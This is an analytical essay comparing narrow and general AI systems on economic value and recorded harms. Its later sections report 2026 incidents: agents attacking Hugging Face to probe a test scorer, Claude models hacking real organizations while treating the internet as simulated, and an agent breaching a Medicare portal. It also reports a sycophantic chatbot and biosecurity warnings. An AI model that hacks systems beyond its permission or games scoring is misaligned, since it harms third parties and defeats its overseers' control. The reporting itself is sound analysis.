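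Image generators have customers. In April 2025, Adobe said people had used its Firefly models to make more than 22 billion images and other items. In March, it had reported more than $125 million in annual recurring revenue from its AI-first products, but only part of that came from image generation because the total included an assistant for reading documents. The total was less than 1 percent of Adobe's $21.5 billion revenue the year before, although Firefly may also have helped Adobe keep subscribers to its other software.

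The number of images generated is a poor measure of value, because people discard many of them. Savings on finished work would be more convincing. Netflix said in July 2025 that generative AI had helped it complete a shot of a collapsing building for the series *El Eternauta* ten times faster than it could have with its usual tools. This is the company's own estimate, and it covers one shot rather than the whole production.

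Image and video generators are also less narrow than the other systems. Tests of Veo 3 showed that a video generator learns a good deal about the world in general, and some of the image-generation business has moved to general chatbots.

### Where the same approach should work

All three fields have plentiful training data. Weather models learn from decades of global records, protein models from a public archive of more than 200,000 structures, and image models from much of the internet. Checking a result also takes little effort compared with the value of a good one. Forecasters can compare a forecast with the weather that follows, a laboratory can test dozens of proteins at once, and a designer can reject a bad picture in a second. A person then decides what to do with the result, and a bad sample usually does little harm if that person notices it in time.

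Even within a single field, progress has been fastest at the stages where many examples and quick checks are available. A weather model trains on thousands of ordinary days, but the monsoon arrives only once a year, which may be why the Indian forecast benefited from historical rainfall records. Protein designers can quickly test whether a protein attaches to its target, but finding out whether a drug helps patients takes years.

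Much valuable work lacks both plentiful past examples and an easy way to check results. A government choosing an industrial policy has few comparable cases to learn from and may wait a decade for the result, which will depend partly on how companies and voters respond. Managing a research programme involves deciding which question to ask, and no archive shows what would have happened if managers had chosen differently. A model can still draft documents for both jobs, but nobody can easily check whether its central advice is right.

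There is less published evidence of these systems' economic value than of their skill. Forecasting centres now run AI ensembles daily and have measured large savings in computing, but nobody has yet measured how many lives or how much money the better forecasts have saved compared with physics-based forecasts alone. In protein design, higher laboratory success rates already save scientists time and materials, but most of the hoped-for value depends on drugs that haven't finished their trials. Image generators earn revenue directly, but some of it is money that customers would otherwise have paid to photographers and illustrators, so revenue can overstate the gain to society.

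## Where general models and agents do better, and what customers pay for

Narrow systems have done best at jobs where examples are plentiful and results can be checked quickly. Yet the big AI companies earn their money from general models, and much of the recent growth comes from agents that write software. If general models win because they are better at each job, narrow systems are unlikely to replace them. But general models might also win because one product is more convenient than twenty, or because investors have put far more money into them.

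### Specialists and generalists on the same tests

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, allows a fairly direct comparison of specialist and general models. In 2024 two specialist systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems and earned 28 of 42 points. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 an advanced version of Gemini, Google's general model, read the problems in English, solved five of them and earned 35 points within the 4.5 hours students get. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general model, with three former medallists as graders.

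Specialist systems still solved as many problems as general models. Aristotle, a prover from the start-up Harmonic, also solved five in 2025, and a computer could check its proofs. The comparison is inexact because the companies didn't disclose how much computing they used. Google had also trained Gemini further on theorem proving and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems. Still, a general model no longer needed a separate prover to solve five problems.

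One nearly fair comparison comes from medicine. Google's Gemma 3, an open general model with 27 billion parameters, scores 74.9 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. MedGemma, a version of the same size that Google trained further on medical material, scores 87.7 percent, so specializing added about 13 points. But DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model without special medical training, scores up to 3 points higher than MedGemma, though Google estimates that it costs about ten times as much to run.

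*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2025) compared two clinical assistants that doctors use, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models on 1,000 test items. The general models scored higher, with OpenAI's GPT-5 first. The researchers couldn't match the systems' computing or data, because the companies keep both private. Some items came from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI designed, which may have favored GPT-5. Exam-style items also give little credit for finding a trustworthy source quickly, which is the main purpose of a clinical tool.

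That difference is visible in law. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research products with ChatGPT. ChatGPT scored 80 percent for accuracy, about the same as the legal products. The legal products averaged 76 percent for the quality of the sources they cited, and ChatGPT scored 70. They could search collections of court decisions, while ChatGPT used the open web, so their advantage in source quality may have come from those collections rather than from the model. Two of the largest legal publishers, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, didn't take part.

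In 2023 Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on a roughly even mixture of financial and general text. It answered 43 percent of one set of questions about company reports correctly, and GPT-4 answered 76 percent. By outside estimates, OpenAI used around a hundred times as much computing to train GPT-4. The result is therefore very weak evidence of what a specialized model could do with the same resources, though people often cite it as proof that specialized models lose.

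Specialists still lead where the data isn't mainly language. A chatbot asked about next week's weather looks up a forecast that another system made. In chemistry, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested how often models could name the exact product of a reaction. GPT-4 succeeded 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.3 percent for a small general model with extra chemistry training and 78.7 percent for a specialist trained only on reactions. General models have improved a lot since then, so the gap has probably narrowed. But in 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that its chemistry model ether0, with 24 billion parameters, beat the leading general models at designing molecules. The specialists in these comparisons had the advantage of training on large collections of the tasks tested, though they were also much smaller.

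Only the comparison between the two Gemma models comes close to isolating the effect of specializing, and even MedGemma began as a general model. A fully narrow medical model of the same size, trained from scratch, would be a better test. If narrow skills need broad training, as they did in the experiment with switches and bits, that model might do badly.

### What the money buys

Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026, which makes its finances unusually visible. OpenAI remains private, so its figures come from leaks and investor presentations.

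| Unaudited figures for 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Annualized run rate | $81 billion at the end of October | about $50 billion at the end of November |

A run rate projects recent sales over a whole year, and each company calculates it differently. Anthropic annualizes the last 28 days of usage fees and one month of subscriptions, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic’s potential record IPO draws orders for six times the shares available*. OpenAI adds a yearly projection of recent usage to its revenue from active subscriptions. OpenAI's run-rate figure comes from unnamed people in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, who also said it had barely changed in two months.

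These numbers can be badly wrong. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, also from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion. The Straits Times reported quarterly revenue of $10 billion (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*), equivalent to $40 billion a year. Even with fast growth during the quarter, that fits $50 billion far better than $70 billion.

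Neither company has published its total revenue from coding or from agents. Anthropic's prospectus only divides revenue by how customers pay. In the first half of 2026, usage fees brought in $13.1 billion and subscriptions $3.2 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese analysis of the filing. The 80 percent from usage fees doesn't measure revenue from agents. Agents run up usage fees quickly because they work through many steps, but a simple chatbot with millions of users does so as well.

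Spending by individual users offers better clues. Office workers on Anthropic's enterprise plan who don't use Claude Code, its coding agent, cost their employers less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter. The top 5 percent of those who do use it cost about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500. This comparison makes the agent look better than it should, since the heaviest users of almost anything spend many times the average. Still, Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* also names Claude Code in particular as a driver of the company's growth.

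OpenAI gives a similar account. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that new agentic coding tools caught on in the third quarter of 2026, and that business customers then overtook consumers as its largest source of revenue. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* also cites an OpenRouter analysis of about 120,000 companies that use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. Anthropic's share of their spending fell from three-quarters at the start of the year to about half in September. Customers evidently switch between general models readily, which suggests that they are buying performance at least as much as a familiar name.

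Chat also remains a large business. About 100 million people, or 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

It's unclear how long the growth from coding will last. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 145 percent from the first quarter to the second, but by 47 percent from the second to the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. Anthropic's run rate rose by another $10 billion in October, which is evidence against saturation, though weak evidence because it covers only one month.

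### Asking for help and handing over the job

Revenue figures don't show whether a person asked for advice or handed over a whole task, but usage studies give a better indication. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified 49 percent of messages as asking for information or advice, 40 percent as asking the model to produce something, and 11 percent as simply expressing something. Most requests to produce something were for writing or another finished output, which the person could then use or discard. ChatGPT in 2025 was thus still mostly a system sampled on request.

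Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found that where businesses had built Claude into their own software, 77 percent of use was automation, in which the customer hands over a task with little back-and-forth. In the Claude chat application, the share was about half. Automation in this sense doesn't require an agent. A business that has a program send Claude 10,000 invoices and store the summaries is delegating the work to a plain conditional sampler.

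*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence about agents. It studies Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. Active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who weren't software developers. Each week, more than 10 percent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

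Within OpenAI, Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for work. Outside the company, adoption was lower and much less even. OpenAI's staff are a poor guide to other users because they work for the company that makes Codex and presumably don't pay for it by the hour. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that all the data comes from OpenAI. The company's employees and paid contractors also wrote the paper.

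The measures also describe requests more than results. A model may not complete the eight hours of work that a user requests. The median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much model output in June 2026 as in November 2025, but output includes approaches that the model tries and abandons.

Large companies are moving from trials of agents to wider use, without much visible effect on profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Only 37 percent of firms reported any effect on operating earnings, no more than the year before. Profits may lag because firms pay for software and training before they benefit. The survey also relies on managers to judge what caused a change in earnings, which is hard.

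### More code than software

AI's effect also weakened between effort and result in programming, according to a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). In the study, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, and downloads showed no corresponding increase.

Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to argue against keeping a person involved, offers a simple explanation, in which the tasks that AI doesn't speed up become the bottleneck. Let s be the share of working time that goes to the automated task, and k the factor by which AI speeds it up. Output then rises by a factor of

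1 / (1 − s + s/k).

Suppose a software release takes 100 hours. Programmers spend 36 of them writing code, and the team spends the other 64 deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with customers. An increase of 180 percent makes k 2.8, so coding takes 13 hours instead of 36. The release now takes 77 hours, and the team can produce 30 percent more releases.

| Change | Hours per release | Gain in releases |
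|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | none |
| Coding 2.8 times as fast | 77 | 30% |
| Coding instant | 64 | 56% |
| Every task twice as fast | 50 | 100% |

The 36-hour figure was chosen to reproduce the study's result, so the match isn't evidence that bottlenecks caused that result. Programmers might also be saving smaller changes more often, which would raise measured activity without more real work. The other 64 hours could also change, and if checking machine-written code added 23 hours, the gain would disappear.

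The last two rows of the table may be the best economic argument for general systems. A perfect narrow tool for coding does less for this team than a mediocre system that helps with everything. When a narrow tool finishes, a person or another tool has to take over, while a general agent can go on to the testing, the documentation and the email to the customer. A set of good narrow tools could in principle do the same, but someone would have to build one for each step, and some steps, such as deciding what to build, have no quick check to train against.

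The argument is limited because a general agent also has a bottleneck if a person must still approve its plans and check its work. Users' attention may be another bottleneck. More releases don't give people more time to try new software, which might explain the downloads. But those counts miss programs that firms write for their own use, and cheaper coding could well have increased those the most.

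Anthropic's own engineering is an extreme case. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or give the share of code that reaches customers without human changes. The company's staff still grew from 940 to 5,300 over roughly the same period, as one would expect if other work had become the bottleneck.

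### What narrow systems might have earned

Sales reflect only the products on offer, so they can't show what customers would have chosen if developers had spent as much on narrow systems as on general ones. No maker of weather or protein models has had a budget close to Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting computing power, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion by the end of the decade.

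Agents have sold best in coding, where a specialized model might also have done well. Coding has enormous amounts of past work to learn from and results that programs can test within seconds, the same advantages that helped narrow systems elsewhere. A model built only for programming would need to understand ordinary requests in English, so it might not be very narrow. But it could perhaps do without knowledge of medicine, law and most of history, and customers who wanted code wouldn't necessarily miss it.

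Revenue also understates the value of narrow systems because much of what they produce is free. Google DeepMind gives away predicted protein structures, and public agencies publish taxpayer-funded forecasts. Sales figures include a chatbot subscription that its owner hardly uses but omit a free hurricane forecast that helps a town evacuate in time.

Developers of general models earn some of their revenue from specialized services. When a law firm subscribes to a research product that runs on Claude, part of its fee goes to Anthropic. The product has a narrow purpose, but its risk depends mostly on the underlying model, which keeps its other abilities. Such sales are some evidence that many customers would be content with a specialized model.

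Sales also don't show that customers value the systems at more than they cost. OpenAI's third-quarter loss was larger than its revenue. Much of that loss came from spending on research and future models, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI loses money on each answer, but its current prices don't cover the full cost of the business. Anthropic is much closer to breaking even.

The sales data supports the claim that customers will pay extra for more capable models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Some customers had little choice about moving to newer models, because the company switches off older ones. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic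 IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the prospectus lists this as a risk. Open models are mostly general too, so customers are paying extra for a better general model. The data doesn't show what they would pay for a specialized model that was better still.

### The old forecasts against the new numbers

Drexler's claim that general agents would "offer no compelling value" has held up worst. Companies now pay billions of dollars for general models, and the fastest-growing products are those that take actions. His broader picture of AI as a collection of services has held up better, because most of the work given to coding agents has a definite end, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and Drexler always allowed for agents with bounded tasks.

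Gwern expected agents to win unless they were considerably worse than tools. The timing of customer spending fits that quite well. Hardly anybody paid for agents until they could reliably finish jobs, and then spending rose within months. Codex displaced ChatGPT inside OpenAI, as Gwern would have predicted, but not yet elsewhere. With 100 million people paying for ChatGPT, it is hard to argue that tools have lost their market.

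Karnofsky's expectation that AI would work as a tool by default described ChatGPT well at first. It is becoming harder to test because companies are combining chat tools and agents. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork, its agent for office work, with its chat application. Even customers who only wanted answers will then have an agent, and they will be able to go from a question to a task with many steps in the same conversation.

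The evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view is mixed. Purchases have spread much faster than their comparison with electricity might suggest. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, the number of customers bringing Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months. But Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished buying a technology from reorganizing work around it, and the evidence on reorganization fits their view much better. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings has not grown, and software releases have risen only modestly. Their claim that businesses will reject poorly controlled agents has been tested less, since a firm that buys an agent but keeps it away from anything important still counts in the sales figures.

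Aguirre forecast that tools would support an enormous industry even if governments prevented AGI. Governments haven't done so, so the forecast hasn't been directly tested. He counts general models under human control as tools, so revenue from chatbot subscriptions supports his forecast, but revenue from largely unsupervised coding agents probably doesn't. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts don't separate these two kinds of revenue.

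## Harms on record from narrow and general systems

Companies now pay for agents that can work for hours and run commands on real computers. In 2026, several such agents broke into systems without authorization. These incidents are directly relevant to loss of control, the risk that is supposed to distinguish general systems from narrow ones. The record for narrow generators consists mostly of people using them to hurt others and researchers warning how they could be used to do so.

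### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In each task of the test, ExploitGym, an agent had to break into a supplied program and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but hundreds of them got online, worked together and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. A summary of the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes only about 5 percent of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI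 model.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

Impossible tasks played a large part in the attack. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Few agents stuck on these tasks gave up, and the agents that spent the most effort on reasoning drove most of the attack.

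The other main factor was the agents' pursuit of a high score. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They continued for days because they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had reached their answers. METR concluded that their main motive for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were reached, so the break-in did not raise any agent's score.

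Training had probably encouraged this. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed to the attack. MacDiarmid and colleagues had earlier seen reward hacking lead to wider misbehaviour in controlled training.

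The agents were clumsy, getting in each other's way and misjudging the one thing they were trying to influence. Even so, OpenAI temporarily lost control of them. Eight days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to the cause, and one OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board as early as May. OpenAI stopped the agents once it understood what was happening.

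METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR says the report notes any redaction important to its conclusions.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three real organizations. A later search found a fourth case. Each time, Anthropic had given Claude a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup, which an outside partner had built, left the model online.

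The model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

Anthropic at first considered these closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models kept describing what they found as part of a simulation. It has since withdrawn that interpretation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from midway points in its run and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model mostly attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let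 them continue, and "recklessness" in pursuing the task.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, which makes the 30 percent figure hard to interpret.

Each of the seven runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise. That counts against the more dramatic fears about AI systems with ambitions of their own. It also means that an agent can do damage just by pursuing a goal somebody gives it.

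### A question about medical spending

OpenAI and Anthropic had told the agents in these cases to hack something, but an agent doing ordinary research also committed a breach, in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts that an internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, first tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data.

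OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the breach happened during an evaluation, while the model was searching for answers. So the agent may have been trying to score well here too.

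All these agents had tools, and at least those in the hacking tests had many hours to use them. They ran in internal tests without the full safeguards of commercial products. Anthropic says the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three cases it studied closely. The incidents are good evidence of what capable agents sometimes do with few safeguards, but much weaker evidence of how often customers' agents do the same.

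### Warnings from chemistry and biology

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug-discovery company reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had used their molecule generator to look for poisons instead of medicines. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates that their software scored as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent and new molecules it predicted would be even more poisonous.

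Nobody made any of the predicted poisons. Some may turn out to be harmless or impossible to make, and a real weapon needs ingredients, equipment and skilled chemists. Still, the exercise shows that limiting a model to one field helps little when the danger lies within that field. Urbina and colleagues recommended controlling access to such models, training scientists in ethics and giving them somewhere to report suspected misuse.

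Later work tested one defence, the software that companies making DNA to order use to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. In a study that Microsoft led and *Science* published in 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing digital designs for more than 70,000 variants. The screening software missed many of them. The researchers kept the weakness confidential while the software's makers worked on a fix. After the fix, the screening programs caught an average of 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3 percent would be harmful.

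Also in 2025, Samuel King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using language models trained on genomes to design whole viruses. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria and might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. The team tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. The models' developers had taken the sensible precaution of leaving viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. However, Maiwald and colleagues closed a similar gap in protein models for less than $80.

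None of the work behind these three results hurt anyone, so the results are warnings. They mostly concern experts, who already know what to do with a design. A general chatbot might matter more to a novice, who needs help with everything besides the design.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with language models or with only the internet, on tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. About four people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with about five of the others (6.6 percent). The language-model group usually did somewhat better on individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible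 range was 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is valuable because it measured what people did at the bench, which exam-style tests of language models reveal little about. It gives some reassurance about the models of that time, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a doubling in the success rate. It also ran from June to August 2025, a year before the break-ins at Hugging Face. The result can't be carried over to later models, which may explain a failed step better, or to agents, which can work on a problem for hours even if a novice doesn't know what to ask.

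### Pictures of real people

Sexual deepfakes, realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people, are the clearest case of a narrow generative skill already causing harm on a large scale. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 percent of which were pornography made without the subject's consent. The tools have since become far easier to use. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

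Attaching an image generator to a popular service multiplies the problem. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. The group extrapolated this figure from a sample. Its count included images of people in revealing clothing, so the images varied widely in severity. Grok is a general chatbot, but the harm came from its image generation.

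X later restricted the editing of photographs of real people. The United States had already passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But removal comes too late to prevent the initial humiliation, and neither measure stops someone from making the images at home with an open image model.

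### Harms that need no agent

Richard Ngo has tried to work out which large-scale risks would remain if AI never became general or agentic. He ended with four questions: what makes global totalitarianism more likely, what makes war between great powers more likely, what makes misuse easier or more harmful, and how people might mistreat AI systems that deserve moral concern.

Ngo argued that a dictatorship currently needs many people to run it, and that the more of their work AI does, the smaller the ruling group can be. He thought manipulation also suits narrow training, because people supply plenty of feedback and human psychology changes slowly. He expected detection tools to help against persuasion aimed at a few powerful people, but thought propaganda aimed at the public would be much harder to restrict. He was less worried about an essential service failing because it depended on a single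 AI system, which he thought ordinary precautions would handle. He called all this very speculative.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* makes a similar case about biological and cyber attacks, but argues that loss of control does depend on AGI. The 2026 break-ins make that second claim doubtful, because the agents at Hugging Face escaped OpenAI's control for days while making mistakes that hardly suggest human-level judgment in every area.

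Transformer also cites GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot that agreed with its users so readily that its flattery may have played a part in several suicides. This case is important here because nobody intended the harm, and the chatbot only had to answer users, without being connected to anything else.

### What each harm required

In the table, "tools" means ways for a system to act on computers without a person in between, and "human intent" means that someone wants the harm to happen. The entries are judgments based on the accounts above.

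| Harm or warning | Broad knowledge | Tools | Pursuit of a goal | Human intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Helped | Yes | Yes, a test score | No |
| Claude's break-ins | Helped | Yes | Yes, a hacking exercise | No, the attack was meant to be simulated |
| Medicare portal | Helped | Yes | Yes, a research question | No |
| Flattery by a chatbot | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sexual deepfakes | No | No | No | Yes |
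| Toxic molecules (warning) | No | No | Only a search for high scores | Yes |
| Redesigned proteins (warning) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Designed bacteriophages (warning) | No | No | No | Yes, to turn such a design to harm |
| Chatbot help for novices (no clear effect) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

In every break-in, the agents had tools and a goal, and nobody wanted the break-in to happen. It is less clear that the agents' broad knowledge contributed. They needed a range of skills to read papers, write code and divide up the work, but a model trained mainly on programming and computer security might have managed most of it. Restricting the agents' tools might therefore have prevented more harm than narrowing their knowledge.

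Harms from narrow generators depend mainly on human intent. A protein or image model produces output only when someone requests it, which protects against accidents like the Hugging Face incident but not against deliberate misuse. The flattering chatbot did harm without either an accident of that kind or a user with bad intentions, so responding only on request isn't enough to make a general system harmless.

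These rows can't be turned into rates of harm. Far more people use general chatbots than protein design software, and AI companies run enormous numbers of tests on their agents. Even if both kinds of system were equally dangerous per use, the general ones would still produce most of the incidents.

Harms from narrow and general systems are also reported unequally. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of records and has notified more than 100 organizations of incidents. Nobody searches the records of protein designers on that scale, and an image model on a home computer may leave no records to search. The victim of a deepfake may never learn that it exists.

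The companies' own reporting has gaps too. OpenAI emailed the Australian government about the Medicare breach almost three months after it happened, and accepted that the breach might never have become known otherwise. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki. OpenAI then admitted it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

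Rates of harm are also hard to compare because there is no common unit of use. In its first review, Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. It had found a seventh by the time it searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and that search found no others as serious, so the rate becomes seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The two rates describe nearly the same events but differ by a factor of almost 3,000. Comparing either rate with harmful images per user or dangerous designs per laboratory would be even harder.

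The "No" entries in the "tools" column are partly a matter of definition, since a pure sampler can't break into anything by itself. If a person copied its commands into a computer, the damage could be the same, but it would be recorded as the person's action.
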